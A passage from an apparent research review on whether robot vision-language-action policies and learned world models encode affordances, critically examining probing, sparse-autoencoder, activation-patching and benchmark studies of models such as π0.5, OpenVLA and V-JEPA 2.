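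A fairer baseline would give the probe both the current embedding and the movement the robot is about to make. If a probe on the network's activity still did better, its advantage would be harder to explain by the planned movement alone. Even then, the test would cover only movements the robot chose, not, for example, closing the gripper around a bowl it was going to leave on the table.

### Features found without labels

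A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a researcher to choose the label before training. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activity h from a large stock of directions uᵢ, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, and most of the strengths αᵢ are zero at any moment. Each direction is a feature, which researchers try to name by examining when its strength is above zero.

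In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to VLAs. They describe three groups of features, for basic motions, for meanings and for particular memorised episodes, and they changed the robot's behaviour by steering some of these features. Training a VLA further on a small dataset increased memorisation. A feature that responds only to one episode does not represent an object property or an affordance in any useful sense, since it would not respond to the same object in another room.

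How common such features are may depend on the method. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training their autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on individual tokens and found many features that kept the same meaning in new episodes.

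In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features by events in the gripper's path. A program reduced each path to a few key points, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the real path. These points tend to fall where the robot approaches, grasps or releases something. Jin and colleagues grouped similar points and looked for features whose strength changed sharply at them.

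Setting one such feature to zero in OpenVLA's last layer cut the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random feature had almost no effect. In π0.5, removing one feature from the vision-language part lowered the success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, but removing a highly ranked feature from the action expert usually reduced it to about zero. In two bowl tasks, strengthening a feature made the robot lift the bowl 6 to 7 cm higher without causing any failures.

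These features influence the movement, but Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Their selection method also favours motion over objects. For example, it detects no event if a cup slips but the gripper stays on the same path.

Jin and colleagues also ran the robot on activity rebuilt by the autoencoder. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the rebuilt activity accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the original, but the robot failed every task. The same substitution barely affected π0.5. The small part of OpenVLA's activity that the features leave out can evidently matter a great deal, so the absence of a graspability feature from a list of the autoencoder's features would not show that OpenVLA lacks one.

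*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives each feature several numbers (three in most of the examples) instead of one, so that it can show both that something is present and which variant it is. In about 52 million activations recorded from over 45,000 episodes, the researchers found features for markers, robot parts, fruit and vegetables, the gripper's opening and the hand's position. The hand-position features are notable because π0.5 receives joint angles and has to compute the hand's position from them or from the images.

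One feature in π0.5 responds to containers, both as words in the instruction and as objects in the camera images. Of the object features, this one is closest to an affordance, since a container is something one can put things in. But in the examples, containers are sorted by kind, not by whether a particular object would fit or this arm could reach inside.

The researchers also edited features at the word in the instruction that names the object. They told the robot to put one object, such as an apple, in a basket, and steered it towards another, such as a banana. Editing two or three features made the robot go for the other object in all 60 trials, and it finished the task in 93% of them. The policy therefore uses these features to select a target, but both objects were graspable before and after the edit.

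Another feature became active when the robot had missed a grasp. The researchers used it to find the moments in the training data when a robot recovered from a missed grasp, and retrained π0.5 so that it didn't learn from them. When the researchers closed the gripper too early, the retrained robot took at least four times as long to reopen it, but it still completed ordinary tasks. Like the collision neurons in the blind navigation agents, this feature records that an attempt failed, not which grasps are possible.

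Ahmed and colleagues had the strictest criteria for naming features. They listed concepts in advance and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes. The list is divided into "state" concepts, such as the gripper being near the bowl or the bowl being grasped or lifted, and "decision" concepts, such as the gripper closing next or the arm moving down next. On four LIBERO tasks, π0.5 had features for 42 to 53 concepts per task. An untrained copy of OpenVLA had none.

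Forcing a decision feature to stay strongly active usually made OpenVLA carry out the decision. For 12 of 14 directions of motion, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the effect was reversed. Forcing the feature for moving in one direction to stay active reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. A feature can therefore accurately indicate a plan and still push the robot the opposite way.

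Ahmed and colleagues label one concept only by whether the gripper is near the bowl. When the feature for this concept is inactive, they describe the policy as not representing the bowl as "within reach", which sounds like an affordance. But the arm may well be able to reach a bowl that is not near the gripper, even one at the other end of the table.

None of the concepts or groups of features described in these studies represents an action that the robot could take but doesn't. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, this is partly because the list of concepts used to name features did not include "graspable", so a feature for it would have gone unnamed or been given the name of the closest concept on the list.

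### Objects the robot leaves alone

Some developers train VLAs to represent what they call affordances. *Afford-VLA* (2026) describes a model that takes the image and the instruction, marks the region the robot should interact with, and passes a compact description of that region to the part that outputs movements. But the marked region is the target of a planned action, so it depends on the instruction. If the instruction changes from the cup to the plate, the region moves to the plate, although the cup is just as graspable as before.

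Few probes, if any, seem to test whether an ignored object is graspable or reachable. The table pairs labels from the studies above with affordances that a probe could test in similar scenes.

| Published label | Study | Kind of content | A related affordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl is in the gripper | Lu and colleagues | Agent-relative property | The gripper could close around the other bowl |
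| The container is open | Lu and colleagues | Agent-independent property | This arm could open the container |
| The robot should move towards the plate next | Lu and colleagues | Planned action | The robot could put the bowl somewhere else |
| The gripper is near the bowl | Ahmed and colleagues | Agent-relative property | The arm could reach the bowl from where it is |
| The robot will take the mug by the handle | Buurmeijer and colleagues | Planned action | The robot could take the mug by the rim |

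LIBERO already has most of what such a test needs. The scenes Lu and colleagues used contain two black bowls, and the instruction sends the robot to only one. A researcher could keep the instruction the same, slide the other bowl across the limit of the arm's reach, and label each position by having the simulator attempt the grasp. The robot would still be heading for the first bowl, so a probe that detected the change in reachability could not be reading the robot's plan. Sliding the bowl the same distance within the arm's reach would test whether the probe merely tracks the bowl's position. As with the single gripper, the researcher would also have to repeat the test with a longer or shorter arm.

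## Do robot policies act on objects, on action possibilities or on remembered positions?

Most objects in a LIBERO task start in nearly the same place every time. A robot can therefore succeed by finding the bowl in the camera image or by going to where the bowl was during training. We can't tell which it does from its success in the usual scenes. Similarly, we can't separate graspability from width by testing with a single gripper.

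The table shows how a robot that has learned to pick up a cup would behave in three altered scenes, depending on the information that guides it. The instruction is the same throughout.

| What guides the robot | Cup moves 10 cm | Arm starts 10 cm to the left | Cup in the usual place is too wide to grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered movements | Goes to the old place | Misses the cup by 10 cm | Tries to grasp it |
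| A remembered position | Goes to the old place | Reaches the cup | Tries to grasp it |
| The cup's current position | Reaches the cup | Reaches the cup | Tries to grasp it |
| The cup's current position and its graspability | Reaches the cup | Reaches the cup | Doesn't try |

### Copying one task's activity into another

Grant and colleagues used activation patching to test what a robot policy's internal activity represents. While the policy ran in the scene for task B, they overwrote part of its activity at every time step with activity recorded during task A. They expected the robot to attempt task A with the objects in front of it if the copied activity represented a task, such as "pick up the cup", and to repeat its movements from task A if the activity represented a path.

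In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from zero).

To score the result, they compared each movement of the injected robot with the movements it made in ordinary runs of A and B. The cosine of the angle between two movements is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each time step, the score is

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

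Steps where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties and are excluded. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps on which Δ is positive. Suppose A's movement is to the left and B's is straight ahead. If the injected robot moves 30° from A's direction towards B's, then Δ = 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37, which counts for A. At 44°, Δ is only 0.02, so the step is a tie.

The override rate for π0.5 was 99.6% over 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of them. The rate was 99.8% for X-VLA and 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. It was much lower for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and the small model SmolVLA (52.1%).

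These two lower figures are averages of very different results. SmolVLA's rate was 78.6% when the injection went into its action expert and 25.6% when it went into the vision-language part. GR00T's ranged from 85.6% on one group of tasks to 33.3% on another, and its overall rate fell to 6.7% when the measure used the hand's actual velocity. Aimless movement would also produce a rate near 50%, whereas a robot that carried on with task B would score close to zero. When Grant and colleagues injected random activity of the same strength into π0.5, its rate was between 45% and 50%.

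Excluding ties barely changes the rate for π0.5, where ties make up 0.3% of steps. In X-VLA, ties make up 60% of steps, and including them lowers the rate from 99.8% to 39.5%.

Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate layer by layer. But they also used a weaker edit on SmolVLA, replacing only what one block of a layer adds to the activity passing through, while in the other models they replaced the layer's whole output. The comparison therefore can't show that the network's design made the difference.

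### The test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 further on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. They injected activity from a block-stacking task while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it moved towards the toy, failed to grip it and then did something else. The arm never switched tasks without an injection, and it switched in one of 48 trials when they injected random activity.

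Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the injected arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. They conclude that the expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a path tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

Without the injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

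### Playback at the last layers

The injection left the arm almost no way of responding to the moved object. π0.5's action expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of 50 movements. Its last layer determines how the noise changes at each step. If a recording replaces that layer's activity every time, the result is

output = A's recorded movements + (new noise − A's noise)

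On the real arm, Grant and colleagues reused A's noise as well, so the second term was zero. They confirmed in simulation that this reproduces A's movements exactly.

The camera therefore had no influence on the arm during the injection. The arm would have gone to the old position whether the rest of the network encoded a path, the block's current position or its graspability. The 50 trials show that the playback worked. They measured a planned action just before it left the network, so they provide very little evidence about how the network arrived at that plan.

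The same problem affects a test of whether the amount of training data matters. Grant and colleagues trained copies of π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the demonstrations for one group of tasks, and with each copy the injected robot followed A in all 54 episodes. They take this as a sign that the binding to coordinates doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But an edit this close to the output should give the same result however the network was trained.

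The objection still holds for OpenVLA-OFT, although they also injected at earlier layers of that model, including the first. The model passes the image, the instruction and the movements through one stack of layers, so replacing the full output of any layer removes the current scene from everything that follows.

The override rate is also a weaker measure of whether the robot follows A's path than its name suggests. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps, π0.5's rate fell only from 100% to 87%, although a robot that makes A's movements in random order isn't following A's path. A separate comparison of whole paths is more convincing. The injected path was closer to A's than to B's in 87% of 338 episodes, though in only 46% of those from the longest tasks.

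The robot could also reach the old position by repeating remembered movements, without the network storing workspace coordinates. In the simulated tasks, π0.5 outputs displacements, such as 2 cm forward and 1 cm down, and the same displacements from the same starting point lead to the same place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the scene rather than the workspace. Moving the whole simulated world together would test this, but they did not try it.

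A fairer experiment would inject only at a middle layer. π0.5's action expert reads from the vision-language part at every layer, so the later layers would still have access to the current image and could correct for the moved object. If the arm still went to the old position, the network must have set the destination by that middle layer.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, suggest that the expert's internal activity retains much of what the vision-language part has extracted about the task, but that not all of it is used in the final movements. They rescaled the activity at one layer to strengthen patterns typical of successful runs, which raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. Rescaling can only amplify or weaken patterns already present, which supports their suggestion. However,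 they chose the rescaling using 15 runs of each task, so some of the information came from outside the network.

### Goals in one part, movements in the other

Grant and colleagues propose that, in the models with a separate action expert, the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert supplies the coordinates. Injecting activity into SmolVLA's expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while injecting it into the vision-language part mostly made the arm stall until time ran out. Consistent with this, probes decoded the robot's state better from SmolVLA's expert and the goal somewhat better from π0.5's vision-language part. Editing the vision-language activity could also substitute for a missing instruction in four of the five models.

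The last result is the strongest evidence because random edits of the same size had almost no effect. Stalling is weaker evidence because damage to any part the robot needs could cause it. The probe results for the two halves of the proposal also come from different models.

A robot policy's goal doesn't always come from the instruction. With an empty instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 31.6% of episodes (down from 91.0%) in a group of tasks where the scene largely reveals the goal, but in only 5.8% (down from 92.6%) in a group where one scene allows ten different goals. When told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

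These goals are planned actions rather than affordances.

### Objects that shift by a few centimetres

The robot's behaviour without any injection is better evidence of what guides it. LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), slightly changes the positions of objects in the LIBERO tasks but keeps the objects visible and the instructions the same. Grant and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 failed every task after these changes, and that π0.5's success rates fell from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the group of tasks.

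Grant and colleagues found a similar weakness in unmodified LIBERO. On one long task, π0.5 failed in all 25 episodes from one range of starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 episodes from the two neighbouring ranges.

Quanyi Li's *VLAs Are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Tasks* (2026) connects this to language. As Grant and colleagues summarise it, Li found that π0 maps the names of objects to the places where they stood in demonstrations, so the word "bowl" would refer to a location. Li also blended the text activity of two tasks and got π0 to chain their movements into a new task, so the model can recombine what it has learned even if it maps names to places.

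Grant and colleagues tested π0.5 in 460 episodes and found that changing the object's name without changing the scene made no statistically detectable difference to where the hand ended up. However, one of the three groups had only 60 episodes and came close to showing an effect. Li's result suggests that π0 uses the name to retrieve a remembered position, while this one suggests that π0.5 may not use the name to choose a position at all. The name does not seem to direct a search for the object in either model.

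The results are less bleak on LIBERO-Plus, a larger benchmark by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025). It contains 10,030 variations on LIBERO tasks, each changing the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout. Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *AffordanceVLA*, list these success rates:

| Model | Robot's starting pose | Layout | All seven changes |
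|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3.5% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 6.8% | 72.7% | 45.5% |
| π0.5 | 78.8% | 86.4% | 84.2% |

The starting-pose scores correspond to the second column of the prediction table. π0 nearly always fails when the arm starts in a different pose, as it would if it were replaying remembered movements. The newer π0.5 usually succeeds, so simple replay can't explain its behaviour. But it could still be moving to a remembered position, because the objects stay in the same places.

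Changing the layout should show whether a robot relies on remembered positions, but the layout category includes both scenes where the target has moved and scenes with only added distracting objects. A robot that goes to a remembered position could pass many of the scenes where the target hasn't moved. This may be why π0 scores 72.7% in this category and zero on LIBERO-PRO.

π0.5 resists these shifts much better than π0 does, but its low LIBERO-PRO scores show that it hasn't overcome them. The real UR10e arm running π0.5 could adjust to an object 10–15 cm away from its earlier position when nobody interfered with its activity. Most likely, π0.5 uses the object's current position within some range of familiar layouts and falls back on learned places or movements outside it. Physical Intelligence has since developed π0.7, but Grant and colleagues say it is still unclear whether that model's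 new abilities come from recombining skills or from a larger stock of memorised movements.

To test for graspability as well as position, researchers would need to test the condition in the last column of the table of predictions, where the object stays in place but no longer fits the gripper. None of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus creates this condition.

### Training on affordance labels

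If ordinary training leaves affordances out, adding them should help. Several groups tried this in 2026, with models whose names are easy to confuse.

In *Afford-VLA*, the component that marks where the robot should act learns from labels made by a separate segmentation model. The component divides each image into 256 patches and passes on a summary of the 16 it rates highest. Adding this component raised the average success rate on LIBERO from 95.4% to 97.4%.

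*AffordVLA* (Kong, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses labels only during training. One model identifies the relevant part of an object from the instruction, such as "hammer handle", and a second model turns the image and that name into a set of visual features. Training then pushes the activity in the twelfth layer of the VLA's vision-language part to resemble those features. On five two-armed tasks in a simulator, the finished model succeeded 61.2% of the time in ordinary scenes and 28.8% in cluttered ones, compared with 31.6% and 6.6% for π0. However, π0 is not the right baseline, because Kong and colleagues based their model on the later π0.5. They also trained a version without the labels, which did worse on several tasks and needed about 5,200 more training steps to reach an average success rate of 45%.

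Yu and colleagues started from π0 and trained it to predict what the target looks like, where in the image to make contact, and the target's three-dimensional shape and placement. Their model scored 95.8% on LIBERO, against 94.4% for π0. A control, π0 trained on the same additional robot data without the affordance labels, scored 92.4%. On CALVIN, a benchmark that gives a simulated robot five instructions in a row, the full model completed 4.33 on average and the control completed 3.93.

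These gains show that the extra training helps, but not that the original networks lacked affordances, partly because most of the labels describe something other than affordances. The marked regions depend on the instruction, so they are targets of planned actions. Yu and colleagues' third prediction, the shape and placement of the target, describes the object without reference to what the robot can do. Removing this prediction reduced the CALVIN score the most, to 4.01.

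*VLAff* (Oh, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) departs furthest from Gibson's meaning of "affordance". It extracts contact regions, hand poses and hand paths from videos of people, and calls them "embodiment-agnostic" affordances because they are meant to transfer to robots. But a pose that lets a human hand hold a mug may be impossible for a two-fingered gripper.

The comparisons also suggest that how the information reaches the part of the model that produces movements matters as much as whether the model has it. When *Afford-VLA* learned to mark regions but did not pass them to that part, success rose only from 95.4% to 95.9%. When it passed them on but training on movements could not adjust the marking, success fell to 91.3%. Kong and colleagues found that giving π0.5 the marked region as an extra image made it worse on most of their eight real-world tasks. An ordinary VLA might therefore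 already represent the right region and benefit from a better way of using that information to produce movements.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version with the same labels and data as the full model but no exchange of information between the three predictions. It scored 90.3% on LIBERO, below the control that had no affordance labels. That control isn't a perfect match for the full model, because it also skipped an earlier stage of training on 8.8 million labelled examples and lacked the part of the network that makes the predictions.

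Yu and colleagues' full model scored 62.9% on LIBERO-Plus, up from 45.5% for π0. It scored 44.2% without the stage that added robot data and affordance labels together. They credit much of the improvement on new camera angles and starting poses to the variety of that robot data. π0.5 scored 84.2% without their affordance components, but they note that its training covered auxiliary targets, such as boxes drawn around objects, as well as movements.

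Researchers could test whether affordance labels add anything beyond object labels by training two copies of a VLA on the same images and movements. One copy would also learn to mark every object, and the other to mark only the objects that fit the gripper. If the second copy did better, particularly after a change of gripper, better attention to objects alone probably wouldn't explain the gain.

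## What do learned world models encode about objects and about the robot?

World models learn without affordance labels, and what they represent depends largely on what they are trained to predict. A model may predict pixels or latents (the network's compressed version of an image), and it may also receive the action that an agent is about to take.

### What the model has to predict

A model that must give a single prediction minimises a squared-error loss by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Tan and colleagues point out that encoding a property therefore lowers the loss only if the property changes this average. A cup's colour affects every future image of the cup, but its mass affects none until something pushes the cup.

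Models that predict pixels have to account for everything in the image. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), compresses each frame of an Atari game into a few symbols and uses a transformer to predict the symbols for the next frame. DIAMOND, another model of Atari games, generates the next frame by gradually removing noise. VideoMAE-v2 learns from ordinary video by filling in hidden patches. A patterned wall can contribute more to the loss in such models than a gripper because it covers more pixels.

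Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, predict latents instead of pixels. An encoder turns images into latents, and a predictor estimates the latents of hidden or future images. The loss no longer requires predicting exact textures, so the encoder can drop them. But the encoder also produces the targets, so it can lower the loss by dropping anything that is hard to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, it gives every image the same latent.

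Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, describe a milder failure that removes motion. Suppose a latent has one part that stays the same throughout a clip and another part, αd, that changes, where α is how strongly the encoder represents the changes. A predictor that simply copies the present latent then makes an average error of

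α² E‖d(t+1) − d(t)‖²

Halving α cuts this error to a quarter, and setting α to zero removes it. The usual safeguards against collapse don't prevent a model from lowering its error this way, because the latents still differ between scenes. In a robot model that Zhao and colleagues trained, the share of variation due to changes within a clip fell quickly during training. They slowed the fall by giving changes over time more weight in the loss and ignoring patches that barely changed, which also raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 30.4% to 36.9%.

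This shortcut makes the encoder more likely to keep information about the table and any objects at rest than about the moving arm. Giving the model the robot's action should make the encoder less likely to drop the arm, because a command such as "3 cm to the left" means the arm's movement is no longer hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues study world action models, which also output the robot's next movements, so representing the arm is useful to them in a second way.

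How far ahead a model predicts also affects how well it encodes velocity. An object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect 16 frames later. In one of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, a probe read velocity with an R² of 0.39 from a model that made three separate predictions of the next step, and 0.64 from a model that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead.

### Breakout and Pong

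Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames from each of two Atari games in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The ball's position is an agent-independent property, while the paddle's position describes the agent's own body.

Linear probes predicted the paddle's position from both models with an R² above 0.99. The best scores for the ball's horizontal position were 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and for its vertical position only 0.58 and 0.57. This gap is little evidence that the models represent the agent better than the ball, because a linear probe on the raw pixels also predicted the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99. The ball is a better test of what the models learned because the pixel probe failed on it. In Pong, which has no bricks, the probes predicted the ball's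 position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND.

Most of this information seems to come from compressing single images. Probes on the encoder in IRIS already reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that makes the predictions added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles changes over time, which probes on single frames would miss. The gap between trained and untrained networks may also be exaggerated, because the probes on the untrained network probably overfitted. Their R² for the paddle was −1.14, worse than always guessing the average, even though the pixels the network received contain the paddle's position in a simple form.

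Zhang then shifted the activity in a middle layer of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of 0.97, and a shift along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of an equal shift along a ball direction. Zhang takes this to confirm that IRIS uses these representations. But the experiment measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang also didn't test random directions for comparison, and almost any large shift would disturb the predictions. The result is therefore weak evidence that IRIS uses the signal to place the ball.

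One affordance in Breakout is whether the paddle can reach the ball before it drops out of play. This depends on the positions of the ball and paddle, the ball's velocity, and the paddle's speed. Zhang did not probe for this affordance.

### Motion and impossible events

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 learn from video without any actions as input. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed both models for the speed, direction and acceleration of a simulated ball, measured in pixels per frame. These labels don't refer to any agent, although they would change if the camera moved.

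Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone, in the paired videos of IntPhys. Accuracy in V-JEPA 2 rose from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95%. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, so the transition doesn't require predicting latents, but the smaller versions didn't show it reliably.

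The two abilities rely on a shared mechanism. When Joseph and colleagues stopped the attention heads at that depth from using nearby patches and frames, the R² for direction dropped from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on IntPhys dropped from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed.

After Joseph and colleagues deleted the vector that a probe used to decode direction, a new probe could still decode it. They had to repeat this about 40 to 50 times before new probes could no longer find direction. Steering along a single vector left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, while steering along all of them brought it within half a degree. They measured success by decoding the direction again, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have predicted a different path for the ball.

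Joseph and colleagues conclude that these models do not work like a physics engine, which would store a quantity such as direction once and reuse it for every purpose. Part of their evidence is that the signals for direction and for impossible events barely overlap. This is not very surprising, because knowing an object's direction doesn't help detect that a cube has become a cone. Steering direction takes many vectors, which is stronger evidence that direction has no compact form. A single probe vector may therefore be a poor tool for testing whether a world model uses an object property.

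In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) got a much weaker result on IntPhys2, a later benchmark. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy, and probes on VideoMAE-v2 did no better than chance. Probes on the same models identified which of four appearances a video had, such as its original colours or a shifted hue, with 97.7% and 95.3% accuracy.

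Hristov and colleagues warn against comparing V-JEPA 2's results on appearance and physical possibility, so the gap between them doesn't show that the model encodes hardly any physics. One task has four possible answers and the other has two. A change of hue also affects the whole picture, so even simple colour and motion statistics identified the appearance 79.1% of the time. Hristov and colleagues infer that some information about physical possibility is present and that V-JEPA 2 has a modest advantage over VideoMAE-v2. They don't attribute this advantage to the training target, since the models differ in other ways.

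They mainly criticise treating a model's prediction error as a measure of how physically surprising an event is. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case it either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. A single threshold on the error, fitted on other scenes, classed about 69% of the possible events as impossible. Gibson's first example of an affordance was a surface that provides support, though for an animal rather than a sphere. Here the error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether a surface supported it.

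They also tested three action-conditioned models. Replacing the true action with a reversed one raised the error in all three, so these models use the action they receive. But changes in colour also raised the error, so a high error after "grasp" would not reliably show that the grasp is impossible.

### What plain prediction leaves out about the robot

LeWorldModel is a small JEPA that learns from camera images and the robot's actions. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) probed it for the state of a simulated arm that moves a cube. All the labels describe the robot's body, movement or the action it took.

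These results are correlations (r), which can be squared for a rough comparison with R². The model's latents revealed almost nothing about the gripper's rotation around its vertical axis (r at most 0.11, or about 1% of the variance). A linear probe could predict how fast the gripper was opening or closing from a pair of latents (r = 0.44) and the arm's joint angles from a single latent (r = 0.71). So receiving the robot's actions during training didn't guarantee a good representation of the robot. Turning the gripper may change the image so little that ignoring it barely increases the predictor's error.

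Yan and colleagues then trained a version that also had to output the robot's state from each latent and the change in joint angles from each pair of latents. The correlation for the gripper's orientation rose to 0.98, as expected, because orientation was now a target. The correlation for the gripper's velocity rose from 0.44 to 0.69, which is more informative because velocity was not a target. A control policy trained on these latents succeeded in 79.3% of real-robot trials, compared with 60.0% for plain LeWorldModel.

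Another option is to make the model recover the action. When Yan and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to do this from two neighbouring latents, gripper velocity improved to 0.67 but orientation stayed unreadable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, argue that such a decoder can take a shortcut. Training may hide clues about the action in the second latent, so that the decoder succeeds without any representation of the change between the two. Their model, also called Delta-JEPA, has to recover the action from the difference alone:

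â(t) = D( z(t+1) − z(t) )

where z is the latent and D is the decoder. If two actions had the same effect on the latent, D could not tell them apart.

In plain LeWorldModel, different actions from the same starting point led to nearly the same predicted latent, while in Delta-JEPA they led to clearly separate ones. Affordances can't be worked out from a model's prediction for each action unless those predictions differ. The clearer separation also helped with planning towards a goal image, raising success on a cube task from 64.1% to 79.3%.

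An action target still doesn't indicate whether the action worked. The command can be the same whether the gripper closes on a cup or on empty air, so D should give the same output for both. Only the model's other loss, for predicting the next latent, encourages it to distinguish a successful grasp from a failed one.

### Mass, friction and other hidden properties

An object's mass is as agent-independent as its width, but no single image reveals it. To learn it, a robot has to push or lift the object, or watch something else do so. A world model could infer the mass from one push and store it to predict the effect of the next, or it could represent only the object's current motion, which the mass has influenced.

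PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues' simulation, is designed to separate these cases. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, in drag (how quickly they slow down) and in stiffness (how hard they push back on contact). The training target mattered most for stiffness. A linear probe recovered nothing about stiffness from the latents of a model trained to predict only future latents, even if the model received touch readings as input. When the model also had to predict the touch readings, the probe's R² rose to 0.43 without touch as an input and 0.50 with it. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the same observations reached 0.78, so the observations contained more information about stiffness than the probe could recover from the latents.

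Stiffness hardly changes how an object moves, but it changes the peak contact force, which explains why only the touch target helped. Recordings from a real robot gave a similar result for the force at its wrist. A probe read the current force with an R² of 0.91 from an untrained network that received force readings. The score was below zero after the network was trained to predict only latents, and 0.88 after it was trained to predict force and the arm's pose as well. Training a network to predict can therefore make information harder for a probe to read. The wrist force depends on what the robot is doing, so it is not a hidden property of an object.

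A model can predict drag's effect on motion without encoding drag itself. When an object is already gliding, Tan and colleagues' model predicts shorter glides for objects with more drag, and the predicted distances change with drag at almost exactly the correct rate. But the object's slowing is visible in those frames, so the model could be extending the motion it has seen. Prediction is harder from the moment the finger releases the object, when there has been little gliding to observe. From that point, a related model's predictions changed with drag at only 7% of the correct rate.

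The results for mass are similar. When the finger was about to push an object at rest, a probe recovered mass with an R² of only 0.10, and the predicted effect of the push varied with mass only 5% as much as it should have. Adding training targets that depended directly on mass raised the R² to 0.48, but the predicted effect still varied only 23% as much as it should have. The same model was also trained on an extra target for drag. A probe could then recover drag almost perfectly while objects were gliding, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further.

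Part of the problem lies in how the output layers are usually trained. Tan and colleagues froze the network trained with these extra targets and trained new output layers to predict the effect of a push. Training the layers directly on that effect gave an error of 0.19, compared with 0.34 when they were trained to predict future latents. The latents evidently contained useful information about the object's response that the usual training did not use.

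*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) supplies information about the hidden properties to its predictor as a separate input. Its simulated T-shaped blocks look the same but differ in friction, bounciness and how hard they are to rotate. Before each forecast, the system pushes a block three times and summarises the result in eight numbers. A small predictor uses these numbers to forecast the features that a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder will produce after a new push.

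The eight numbers reduced the error of the one-second forecast by 11.6% to 12.8% on new blocks. They made no clear difference to the forecast at 0.2 seconds, when the pusher had barely made contact. Giving the predictor the raw measurements from the test pushes worked about as well, so summarizing them in eight numbers wasn't essential.

Jin and Chou also prove why such knowledge can help only through motion. Let ε be the lowest possible error given some information, C what the predictor receives about the new push, m the eight numbers, θ the true physical properties and P the true future positions of the block. Then

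ε(C) ≥ ε(C, m) ≥ ε(C, θ) ≥ ε(C, P)

The last step holds because friction doesn't change how a block looks, so knowing its friction doesn't help someone who already knows where the block will be. In the experiment, the true properties reduced the error by 22.9%, and the true future positions reduced it by 28.5%.

Jin and Chou did not probe V-JEPA 2 for hidden properties, and their targets could reflect those properties only through the block's movement. The eight numbers describe how fast the block would move and turn after a standard push at two distances from its centre, together with the uncertainty. They do not include friction or bounciness. This description is closer to an affordance than any label in the probing studies because it covers what a possible push would do, but people designed it and the network did not learn it.

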